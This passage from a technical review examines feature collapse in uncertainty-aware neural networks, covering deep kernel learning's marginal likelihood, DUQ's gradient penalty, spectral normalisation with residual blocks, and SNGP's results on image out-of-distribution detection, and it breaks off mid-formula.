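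### How deep kernel learning rewards closeness

Deep kernel learning replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process and trains it together with the feature extractor. For regression, training maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training targets after averaging over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

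The vector y lists the N training targets. K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training features, σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The second term measures data fit. The first, the complexity term, contains a determinant that measures the volume of target values that are plausible under the model. Spreading probability over a larger volume leaves less for each set of target values, so a smaller determinant raises the marginal likelihood.

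With two training inputs, unit kernel variance and σ² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k², where k is the kernel value between their features. If the features are far apart, k = 0 and the log determinant is log 1.0201, or about 0.02. If the features coincide, k = 1 and the log determinant falls to log 0.0201, or about −3.91. The complexity term alone therefore always favours moving the two points together.

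The data-fit term depends on the targets. The table shows the log marginal likelihood, without its constant, when both targets are 1 and when one is 1 and the other is −1. The kernel has a length scale of 1.

| Kernel value k | Feature distance | Log determinant | Log marginal likelihood, equal targets | Log marginal likelihood, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | very large | 0.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
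| 0.5 | 1.18 | −0.26 | −0.53 | −1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | −1.56 | 0.26 | −8.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −3.91 | 1.46 | −98.05 |

Moving the points together helps if their targets agree and hurts a lot if they don't. An ordinary Gaussian process can barely exploit this, because its inputs are fixed and it has only a few adjustable settings. For example, a longer length scale raises all the kernel values, including those between inputs with different targets. A neural network, however, can move inputs individually.

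Different targets do less to prevent feature collapse when the noise variance is large. With σ² = 1, merging the two points with opposite targets lowers the log marginal likelihood by only 0.36, compared with 97 when σ² = 0.01. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) suggests, as a speculative explanation for its results, that learned noise can hide collapsed epistemic uncertainty in this way.

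### The dispute over the complexity term

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the complexity term dominates the outcome of training. Most kernels include an adjustable overall variance s², so one can write K + σ²I = s²A, where A contains the remaining kernel settings and the relative noise. Setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to s² to zero gives

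s² = yᵀA⁻¹y / N

With this value, the data-fit term is exactly −N/2 for any kernel, so any difference in marginal likelihood between two fully trained models must come from the complexity term. Ober and colleagues conclude that training will push a flexible kernel to correlate all the training points, including those that should not be correlated.

Ober and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional regression with 200 points, using a network that reduced each input to two features. The data-fit term settled near −100, as the proposition predicts. The kernel values were close to their maximum across the input range. The fitted curve was jagged, extrapolated wildly, and overfitted more than the same network trained with a squared-error loss. Fits with less correlation had lower marginal likelihoods. When they averaged over many sampled settings of the network's weights instead of choosing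 the best one, the problem disappeared.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found a gap in the argument. The best s² depends on the kernel and the targets, so it cannot be treated as fixed while the rest of the kernel changes. Substituting it into the complexity term gives

(N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / N) + ½ log|A|

and the first part still measures how well the kernel fits the targets. Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. If it were right, ordinary Gaussian processes would learn enormous length scales and fit nearly straight lines, which they don't.

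The two-point example supports their correction. With a relative noise of 0.01, merging two points improves this expression by lowering it by 2.65 if their targets are equal, but raises it by the same amount if their targets are opposite. The objective therefore does not favour correlating every pair of points. It still rewards merging points with equal targets, however, and the correction does not account for the nearly uniform correlations that Ober and colleagues observed.

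### What the 2021 proof establishes

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues connect the complexity term to feature collapse. Their proposition states that the marginal likelihood can become arbitrarily large if the feature extractor may map data points arbitrarily close together. They call the proof informal, and it has three steps:

1. At the optimum, the data-fit term equals −N/2, as Ober and colleagues showed, which leaves the complexity term.
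2. If two training inputs get the same features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero.
3. If the learned noise also tends to zero, log|K + σ²I| tends to minus infinity and the marginal likelihood grows without bound.

The third step is essential because, with σ² fixed at 0.01, two points with unit kernel variance cannot push the log determinant below −3.91. The proof also overlooks the targets, which matter for a reason that Wilson and colleagues later identified. The proposition holds if a single pair of training inputs has equal targets, but merging a pair with different targets as the noise vanishes lowers the marginal likelihood. As van Amersfoort and colleagues note, a real network's limited capacity also keeps the likelihood finite, so training does not reach the limit that the objective permits.

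In their abstract, they go further and claim to show that the objective pushes "far-away" inputs onto the features of training points. The proof does not establish this. Every entry of K compares two training inputs, so moving the features of an OOD input changes neither the determinant nor the data fit.

The argument extends to OOD inputs only if we assume that a network that merges training inputs by discarding some property also discards that property for all other inputs. In the two-number example, a network can merge training inputs by setting the weight on x₂ to zero, which also maps (1, 1000) to the same place as those inputs. But a function that ignores x₂ only between −5 and 5 merges nearly all the same training inputs and keeps (1, 1000) far from them. If no training input has an x₂ outside that range, both functions have the same marginal likelihood.

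The assumption that networks behave like the first function has to be tested by experiment. In the 2021 paper, a Gaussian process on an unconstrained, fully connected network was confident far from the two crescents it was trained on, which is consistent with the assumption. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still cites feature collapse as its reason for constraining the network inside a deep kernel.

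### From regression to classification

The formula for the marginal likelihood assumes that the targets are numbers with Gaussian noise, while most work on feature collapse concerns classifiers. Ober and colleagues say their theory applies directly only to regression. Part of the argument carries over to classification, but the unbounded reward does not, because the marginal likelihood of a set of class labels is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas a density over numerical targets has no such limit.

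Suppose the Gaussian process has mean zero and the label is the sign of its value. If two inputs have unrelated features, the probability that both labels are positive is 1/4. If their features coincide, that probability rises to 1/2, and the probability that the first label is positive and the second negative falls from 1/4 to zero. For 1,000 inputs of one class with unrelated features, merging them all raises the probability of their labels from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1/2. The incentive to merge inputs of the same class is therefore still strong, but merging cannot raise this probability above 1/2.

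Real classifiers add a complication, because the exact marginal likelihood is too hard to compute. Deep kernel methods maximise a lower bound on it instead:

expected log-likelihood of the labels − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The vector u contains the Gaussian process's values at a small set of learned inducing points, which summarise the training set. The KL divergence measures how much the fitted distribution q differs from the prior p. Ober and colleagues note that this divergence contains ½ log|K|, with K computed at the inducing points, and expect the same over-correlation as in regression.

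This argument is weaker than the one for regression. The divergence also contains −½ log|S|, where S is the covariance of q, and the two terms cancel when q equals the prior. The inducing points are free parameters in feature space, so training can move them closer together without moving the features of any image.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend their proof to the bound by citing a theorem that the bound becomes tight with enough inducing points. According to Ober and colleagues, that theorem covers Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, and the evidence for other likelihoods is empirical. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUE, uses only ten inducing points for CIFAR-10.

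Ober and colleagues therefore tested classification. They started from a network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits and compared three ways of continuing. Further softmax training did not reduce test accuracy. Training the network jointly with a Gaussian process reached a low loss but overfitted significantly. Training only the Gaussian process, with the network fixed, gave the highest loss but also the best test accuracy, by a small margin. The harm thus came from letting the new objective change the features, not from the Gaussian process itself.

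In these digit experiments, each training step used the whole dataset. Most training uses small random batches, whose noise discourages overfitting, and Ober and colleagues consider this effect the main reason that deep kernel learning works in practice. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 500 on CIFAR-10, the average test log-likelihood fell from −1.13 to −1.45 for the jointly trained model but rose from −1.14 to −1.07 for the model with a fixed network. These results support the claim that the objective correlates training points too strongly, but all of the tests used familiar kinds of images, so they don't show where the network maps OOD inputs.

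### Why collapse leaves test scores unchanged

Test likelihood can reveal overfitting in a deep kernel model, as on CIFAR-10, but it does not reveal the collapse of OOD inputs, because an ordinary test set contains no such inputs. In the two-number example with 5% label noise, the best classifier has 95% accuracy and an average test log-likelihood of −0.199, whether or not its features keep x₂. A test input has an x₂ beyond ±10 with probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so even a billion test examples would almost certainly include none.

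The same happens with images. In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel models without constraints on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies, 93.6% and 93.7%, were too close to be much help in choosing between them, but one distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN no better than chance and the other did much better.

### Why narrow feature spaces raise the risk

One of those two models was based on a design from *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017), which presented Gaussian processes on top of deep networks as promising architectures that "know when they don't know". According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, the original design reduced the features to 25 dimensions, which increased the risk of collapse.

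If training puts label information first, a narrow feature space forces out much of the other information that might distinguish a familiar image from an unfamiliar one. A softmax layer needs at most nine feature dimensions to separate ten classes. That leaves at least 16 dimensions for other information in a 25-dimensional feature space, and at least 631 in the 640-dimensional space that DUE uses.

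This is also hard to detect from test scores. Ober and colleagues varied the number of features on CIFAR-10 from 2 to 50. They needed at least 10 to fit the data well and saw only minor differences beyond that, so they used 10 for convenience. Ten features are a reasonable choice for accuracy, but they leave almost no room for information that isn't needed to predict the labels.

A network with a wide feature space may not use the extra dimensions. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 features on single-domain images, and on six of the eight datasets the variance still occupied about as many directions as there were classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed the 25-dimensional layer and constrained the feature extractor in the same model. They did not test the width separately, so their results do not show how much the extra dimensions help on their own.

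## Gradient penalties

The earliest remedy for feature collapse was a penalty on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed it in 2020, in the paper where they named the problem, and added it to their centroid method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ).

### Centroids and the one-against-rest loss

DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one kernel value K_c per class, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the transformed features W_c f(x) move away from the centroid e_c. Networks of this type predate modern deep learning, but researchers abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients became too small to train with. Van Amersfoort and colleagues changed the loss and how the centroids move.

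The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L(x, y) = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term pulls the features towards the correct centroid, and the second pushes them away from the rest. If every K_c is 0.01, the first term alone adds 4.6 to the loss, even though the wrong classes also score low. A softmax loss depends only on how the classes compare with one another, so it doesn't penalize features for fitting no class.

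The centroids follow a moving average instead of the gradient. After each batch, training updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c for every class:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)n_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_c f(x_i)

e_c = m_c / N_c

The sum runs over the n_c examples of class c in the batch. With γ = 0.999, the value used for images, a batch's weight halves after about 690 more batches, so no single batch can move a centroid far. Without weight decay, the loss would still drive the centroids further and further apart.

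The matrices W_c offer some protection against collapse. The matrix for one class can discard a property of the input while f keeps that property for the other classes. But the score depends on f(x) only through these matrices, so a property that all of them discard has no effect on the score.

With these changes, DUQ without a gradient penalty matched softmax accuracy. Both reached 92.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10 DUQ reached 94.2% and softmax 94.1%.

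### What the penalty measures

The full training objective adds this term to the loss:

λ · [ ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 ]²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes with each number in the input, so it has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The penalty is zero when the gradient's Euclidean norm is 1, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the classification loss.

Gradient penalties go back to 1992, when Drucker and LeCun used one to improve generalisation. They pushed the gradient towards zero. DUQ also has to push it up, and for this van Amersfoort and colleagues borrowed a two-sided penalty from work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. The one-sided alternative only caps the gradient:

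λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)

| Gradient norm | One-sided penalty (λ = 1) | Two-sided penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

A constant function escapes the one-sided penalty entirely but pays the two-sided one at every input.

Both versions make training slower. Ordinary training runs the network forwards and then works backwards once to find how the loss changes with the weights. With a gradient penalty, the loss includes a gradient with respect to the input. Training must first work backwards to the input to compute this gradient, then work backwards through that calculation to find how the gradient changes with the weights.

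Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise the gradient of the sum of the kernel values because the sum is a single number with an exact gradient, though they concede that it is not the obvious place for a penalty. Penalising the gradient of the features would seem more natural, since those are what collapse, but DUQ has 512 features on CIFAR-10, and finding all their gradients for every image takes a great deal of computation. They tried a less demanding estimate based on random combinations of the features, and did the same for the vector of separate kernel values. Both methods sometimes worked on the two crescents. Reusing the same random combination for a whole batch helped there but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets.

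### The two crescents

The main evidence for the two-sided version comes from the toy problem of the two crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points and mapped its certainty over the plane. Both without a penalty and with the one-sided penalty, regions of high certainty extended from the crescents far into empty space. With the two-sided penalty and λ = 1, the network was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them.

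The contrast is striking, but there is only one picture per setting, with no score and no count of repeated runs. The colours are also scaled separately within each figure, so the maps show where each network is relatively certain but not how certain it is. These pictures are the paper's only comparison of the one-sided and two-sided penalties. The image experiments compare the two-sided penalty with none, so they cannot show whether a gain comes from preventing small gradients or large ones. In later studies of generative adversarial networks, researchers preferred the one-sided penalty.

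### Results on images

For the first image test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on Fashion-MNIST and used its uncertainty to pick out the handwritten digits of MNIST. They chose λ on a third dataset, NotMNIST, because the penalty tends to lower accuracy, and choosing λ by the MNIST score would have given the method an unfair advantage. The table gives averages over five runs.

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
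|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best setting raised the MNIST score by only 0.007, about the standard deviation between runs, and every value of λ from 0.2 upwards scored lower than no penalty. The choice of λ was also uncertain, because the NotMNIST score was 0.946 at both 0.05 and 0.5, and choosing 0.5 would have lowered the MNIST score to 0.932.

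DUQ still did far better on this pair than a softmax network of the same design (0.843) or an ensemble of five (0.861). It scored 0.948 without the penalty, so nearly all of that lead came from the centroids and the loss. A generative model, which takes much more computation to train, reached 0.994.

The penalty mattered much more when the training set was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from SVHN:

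| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| Softmax network | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |

DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 13.9% to 7.3%, which brought DUQ close to the ensembles, but accuracy also fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. This time van Amersfoort and colleagues set λ without any OOD images, by checking how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation data. This is a better procedure because some OOD examples, such as images of a new disease, can't be collected in advance.

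Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty helps so much more on CIFAR-10 because images within a class vary more, so training pushes the network harder to collapse varied inputs onto the centroid. They did not test this explanation.

### Why a gradient of norm 1 does not prevent collapse

Features can still collapse under a two-sided gradient penalty. The argument for the penalty is that a function whose gradient stays away from zero cannot be locally constant, but collapse does not require a locally constant function. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of norm 1 at every point, so a penalty on f would be zero everywhere, even though f does not depend on x₂. Kernel values computed from x₁ alone have the same problem, because their gradient also points along x₁.

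With images, this can happen in many more directions. At any given image, the gradient of the sum of the kernel values gives one direction among 3,072, and the sum can stay unchanged to first order along the other 3,071. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument "speculative", note that the penalty does not affect sensitivity in directions orthogonal to the gradient, and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

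The penalty does not guarantee smooth features either. Halfway between two centroids, a small step towards one raises its kernel value by as much as it lowers the other's, so the gradient of the sum is zero there, however quickly the features change with the input. Bounding the gradient of the sum therefore does not give the feature extractor an upper bound K_U, and a positive gradient at the training inputs does not give it a lower bound K_L.

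The sum also cannot have a gradient of norm 1 everywhere. With ten classes, it lies between 0 and 10. If the norm were always 1, following the steepest upward path for more than 10 units of distance would push the sum past its maximum, so the sum must flatten out somewhere. Training applies the penalty at the training inputs, so the gradient elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates.

At the training inputs, the penalty also conflicts with the classification loss. The loss is lowest when the features are exactly on their centroid, but the kernel value is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero. If the other classes' kernel values are negligible, the two-sided penalty at that point is λ. The penalty pushes the features away from the centroid only once they are slightly off it, because the derivative of (g² − 1)² with respect to the gradient norm g is 4g(g² − 1), which is zero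 at g = 0.

A compromise is possible if the features change steeply near the training data. With the CIFAR-10 settings, 512-dimensional centroids and σ = 0.1, the gradient of K_c with respect to the transformed features W_c f(x) peaks at about 0.27, when K_c = 0.61. For the input gradient to be 1 there, the network and W_c together must stretch some small input step at least 3.7 times. At K_c = 0.99, where the classification loss is much lower, they must stretch it about 16 times. Moving an input a short way in such a direction sharply lowers its kernel value, which may be why the penalty helps in practice. But this is sensitivity near the training images and in one direction at a time, and it comes from strong stretching, which the smoothness condition is supposed to limit.

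Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried a feature extractor built from invertible layers, which cannot give two different inputs the same features. It worked well on the crescents. On images, they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it, and without reducing dimension it used an unreasonable amount of memory.

### Cost and later use

DUQ takes about five times as long to train as a softmax network, and the penalty accounts for most of that time. Without the penalty, one pass through the training data took 27 seconds instead of 103. A year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues described the penalty as a soft constraint whose effect and stability depend on its weight in the loss. They switched to spectral normalisation, which they found faster and more effective.

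Tests on larger datasets gave mixed results. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) reports results for DUQ trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. DUQ's average AUROC against SVHN was 0.887, above the 0.829 of an ensemble of five, but its standard deviation over three training runs was 0.063, compared with 0.009 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, DUQ was clearly worse than the simplest baseline, the highest softmax probability, on one set of OOD images (0.733 against 0.804) and far better on another (0.714 against 0.282).

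*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) left DUQ out of its ImageNet comparison of 18 other methods because of "memory and stability issues", and tested it only on CIFAR-10. The gradient penalty may not be the main reason for the memory problem, because DUQ also needs a separate matrix W_c for every class. With 512-dimensional centroids, 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, these matrices would contain about 1.05 billion weights, roughly 40 times as many as the ResNet-50 that produces the features.

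The penalty was still in use in 2026. Hofman and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.5, the value used in 2020, and it performed slightly worse than a plain softmax network. Against the similar images of CIFAR-100, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.857 and the softmax network 0.872. On less similar datasets, the averages were 0.902 and 0.912, a difference within the variation between runs. They did not test DUQ without the penalty, so the result is evidence against DUQ as a whole rather than the penalty specifically.

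In an active learning test on CIFAR-10, DUQ's accuracy averaged 82.4% over the labelling rounds, compared with 81.5% for a softmax network that chose the images on which its top two classes were closest, and 84.3% for an ensemble. On a dataset of measurements of printed letters, however, DUQ averaged only 20.2%, while an ordinary network that chose examples to label at random averaged 93.4%. A gap that large suggests that DUQ's classifier failed to train, whatever the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

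## Spectral normalisation with residual connections

A gradient penalty acts only at the training inputs. Spectral normalisation limits the weights, so any bound it gives holds at every input, including those far from the training data. Alone, it limits only how much a layer can stretch distances. The lower bound on distances, K_L, comes from the residual connections around the layers.

Liu and colleagues chose to combine spectral normalisation with residual connections in 2020, partly because they thought the two-sided gradient penalty worked poorly with residual networks. Pushing the gradient norm of x + g(x) towards 1 can push g towards zero, so the block then just copies its input.

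### Estimating and limiting the spectral norm

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector:

‖W‖₂ = max ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖, over all vectors v other than zero

The spectral norm equals the largest singular value of W. For inputs x and y, the layer's outputs differ by W(x − y), so the spectral norm is also the layer's smallest valid K_U, or Lipschitz constant. Activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant of several layers in a row is at most the product of their spectral norms.

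Computing the singular values exactly at every training step would take too long. Power iteration estimates the largest one by repeating two multiplications, starting from a random v:

u = Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

The estimate is σ̂ = ‖Wv‖. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates. For example, if W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, a v with two equal coordinates gives an estimate of 2.24, which rises to 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. The weights change little between training steps, so v can carry over from one step to the next, and Liu and colleagues found that one round per step was enough.

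Training then rescales the weights if the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient c:

W ← c · W / σ̂ if σ̂ > c; otherwise W stays as it is

The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the rescaled matrix's norm can still be above the limit. With the early estimate of 2.24 and c = 0.9, the example matrix would have a norm of 1.21 after rescaling. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, therefore checked the norms after training with an exact but slower method.

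Spectral normalisation needs an approximation for convolutions because their full matrices are enormous. A convolution is a linear operation that applies the same small filter at every position of an image. If a layer's input and output both have 160 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, its matrix has about 27 billion entries. One shortcut reshapes the filter weights into a small matrix and normalises that instead. This is exact for filters one pixel wide, but not for larger ones. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has norm 1 when written as a row of numbers, but it triples every pixel of a uniform image, except at the edges.

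Behrmann and colleagues instead ran power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, which avoids building the full matrix. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the same method in DUE, their deep kernel model. The method still underestimates the convolution's true norm, but more iterations bring the estimate closer.

### What one residual block guarantees

Let f(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. For any two inputs,

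f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second bracket has a length of at most L · ‖x − y‖. It can add to the first bracket or cancel part of it, so by the triangle inequality

(1 − L) · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x − y‖

The residual connection carries the difference between the inputs forward, and g changes too little between them to cancel it. Without that connection, the distance between the outputs has no lower bound, because a weight matrix of zeros satisfies any limit on the spectral norm.

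The bound also makes the block invertible. To recover x from the output z, Behrmann and colleagues start with x = z and repeatedly replace x with z − g(x). With g(x) = −0.5x and z = 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching the correct answer, 2. Each round shrinks the error to at most L times its previous size, so the process can reach only one answer, and two different inputs can't share an output. Networks built from these blocks classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as well as ordinary residual networks.

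In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) restate the result with a different lower constant, 1/(1 + L), and credit it to Behrmann and colleagues. This appears to be a slip. In the original lemma, the inverse of f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L), which gives f a lower constant of 1 − L.

The function g(x) = −L · x shows that the correct constant is 1 − L. It gives f(x) = (1 − L) · x, which multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − L. With L = 0.9, distances fall to 0.1 of their original size, while the printed constant would rule out anything below 0.53. The error doesn't affect the main results of Smith and colleagues, which need only some constant above zero.

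### How depth weakens the guarantee

The constants of successive blocks multiply, so for n blocks with the same L, the guaranteed constants are K_L = (1 − L)ⁿ and K_U = (1 + L)ⁿ, as Liu and colleagues state in their central proposition. The table shows these constants for ten blocks.

| L of each block | K_L | K_U | Distortion K_U/K_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 59,049 |
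| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | unlimited |

A nearest-neighbour score is guaranteed to separate familiar from OOD inputs only if the OOD inputs are farther from the training data by a factor greater than the distortion. At L = 0.9, the distortion is six trillion. The features are formally bi-Lipschitz, but a K_L of 10⁻¹⁰ allows partial collapse so severe that rounding errors could hide the difference between two inputs.

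These are worst cases. Distances shrink by the full factor only if every block cancels the same difference as strongly as it can, and a trained network may never come close to that. But the theorem doesn't exclude it, so we need measurements to show that a particular network preserves distances well.

A smaller L gives a stronger guarantee but a less flexible network. To keep K_L above one half over ten blocks, L must stay below about 0.067, and each block can then barely change its input.

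### Coefficients above 1

The lower bound falls to zero when L reaches 1. For example, g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the residual block x + g(x) then maps every input to zero.

In practice the limit is well above 1. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3. Smith and colleagues give 3 to 6 as the typical range and point out that values in this range do not guarantee a lower bound. The limit on the whole block is looser still, because c applies to each layer. If g contains two convolutions, the product of their limits is 9 for c = 3 and 36 for c = 6.

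These values were chosen to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend trying coefficients of 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest one that does not reduce accuracy. They found that values between 0.95 and 1 were enough for dense layers but that convolutions needed larger ones, probably because the method controls the norm of a convolution imprecisely and because batch normalisation and dropout also rescale the layers.

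A network with a coefficient of 6 can still be sensitive to its input, because L < 1 is a sufficient condition for sensitivity but not a necessary one. For example, g(x) = 3x violates the condition, but the block then computes 4x, which keeps distinct inputs distinct. However, a coefficient of 6 also allows g(x) = −x, which makes the block output zero for every input, so the constraint no longer guarantees sensitivity. If a layer's norm never reaches 6 during training, the layer is never rescaled.

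Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a different mechanism might explain why the method works with convolutions. Lowering c below 1 wouldn't restore the bi-Lipschitz guarantee for most image classifiers, because they have fewer features than input dimensions, and Smith and colleagues prove that no such network can be bi-Lipschitz. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether spectral normalisation improves OOD detection.

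### Why batch normalisation escapes the control

Most image classifiers also contain batch normalisation layers, and SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises only the convolutions. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of the features with statistics from the current batch of training examples:

output = γ · (input − mean) / √variance + β

The scale γ and shift β are learned. The layer stretches channel i by |γᵢ|/√varianceᵢ, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors. A channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 stretches distances tenfold.

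Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these factors in 15 Wide ResNets trained with a softmax layer and without spectral normalisation. The largest were around 12, and 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. These figures describe ordinary training rather than SNGP.

When batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, it also cancels almost all of the effect that spectral normalisation's rescaling has on the function the two layers compute together. Suppose spectral normalisation divides the convolution's weights by ten. The standard deviation of every channel also falls by a factor of ten, and batch normalisation divides by it, so the output is the same as before, except for a slight difference caused by the small constant that implementations add to the variance.

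The correction in DUE treats batch normalisation like any other layer. It computes the layer's largest stretching factor and, if that exceeds the coefficient c, divides γ by the ratio of the factor to c. With c = 3, a layer whose largest factor is 12 has its γ divided by 4. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that this bounds the upper constant of the entire network. The correction doesn't provide a lower constant, because the limits on the layers in g still multiply to far more than 1. If g has two convolutions and two batch normalisation layers, each with a limit of 3, the product of the limits is 81.

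### SNGP and its output layer

SNGP stands for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues designed it around a property they call distance awareness. A model has this property if some summary u of its prediction, such as its variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function, so that uncertainty rises with distance. Their average squared distance is a poor choice for d, since it can be smallest in an empty gap between training points. The practical aim is only that the uncertainty should be low near the training data and high far from it.

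The output layer approximates a Gaussian process with random features. It turns the feature vector h = f(x) into D cosines:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

W contains random draws from a standard normal distribution, and b contains random shifts between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. On average over these draws, Φ(h) · Φ(h′) equals exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the kernel of the Gaussian process. With D = 1,024, as in the image experiments, the product for two distant points typically differs from the kernel value by about 0.03.

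The logit of class k is Φ(h) · β_k, where β_k is a vector of learned weights. This is a linear model, so its uncertainty has a convenient approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with covariance Σ_k:

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ

variance of logit k at x = Φ(x)ᵀ Σ_k Φ(x)

The sum runs over the training examples, and pᵢₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k for example i. Each example makes the model more certain about inputs with similar cosines. To make a prediction, SNGP draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussians and averages their softmax probabilities. The draws take little compute because the network itself runs only once.

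The prediction thus depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary, which the mean logits reflect, and its distance from the training data, which the variance reflects. Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that both distances deserve equal weight. But on their two-dimensional toy problems in 2020, uncertainty computed from the class probabilities followed the decision boundary more closely than the variance did. They suggested then that the variance might be the better signal for OOD detection.

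### Results on images and text

In 2020 Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with other methods on a 28-layer Wide ResNet, averaging over ten runs. They measured OOD detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. AUPR is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of OOD inputs in the test set at chance level. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

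| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

SNGP detected OOD images better than an ensemble of ten networks, took about a sixth of the time per image, and was almost as accurate as a single softmax network. The ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than SNGP. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, SNGP again had the highest AUPR, 0.923 against SVHN and 0.801 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.888 and 0.780 for the ensemble.

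The choice of uncertainty score probably exaggerates the lead over the softmax network. Liu and colleagues scored every method by

u(x) = K / (K + Σ_k exp(logit_k))

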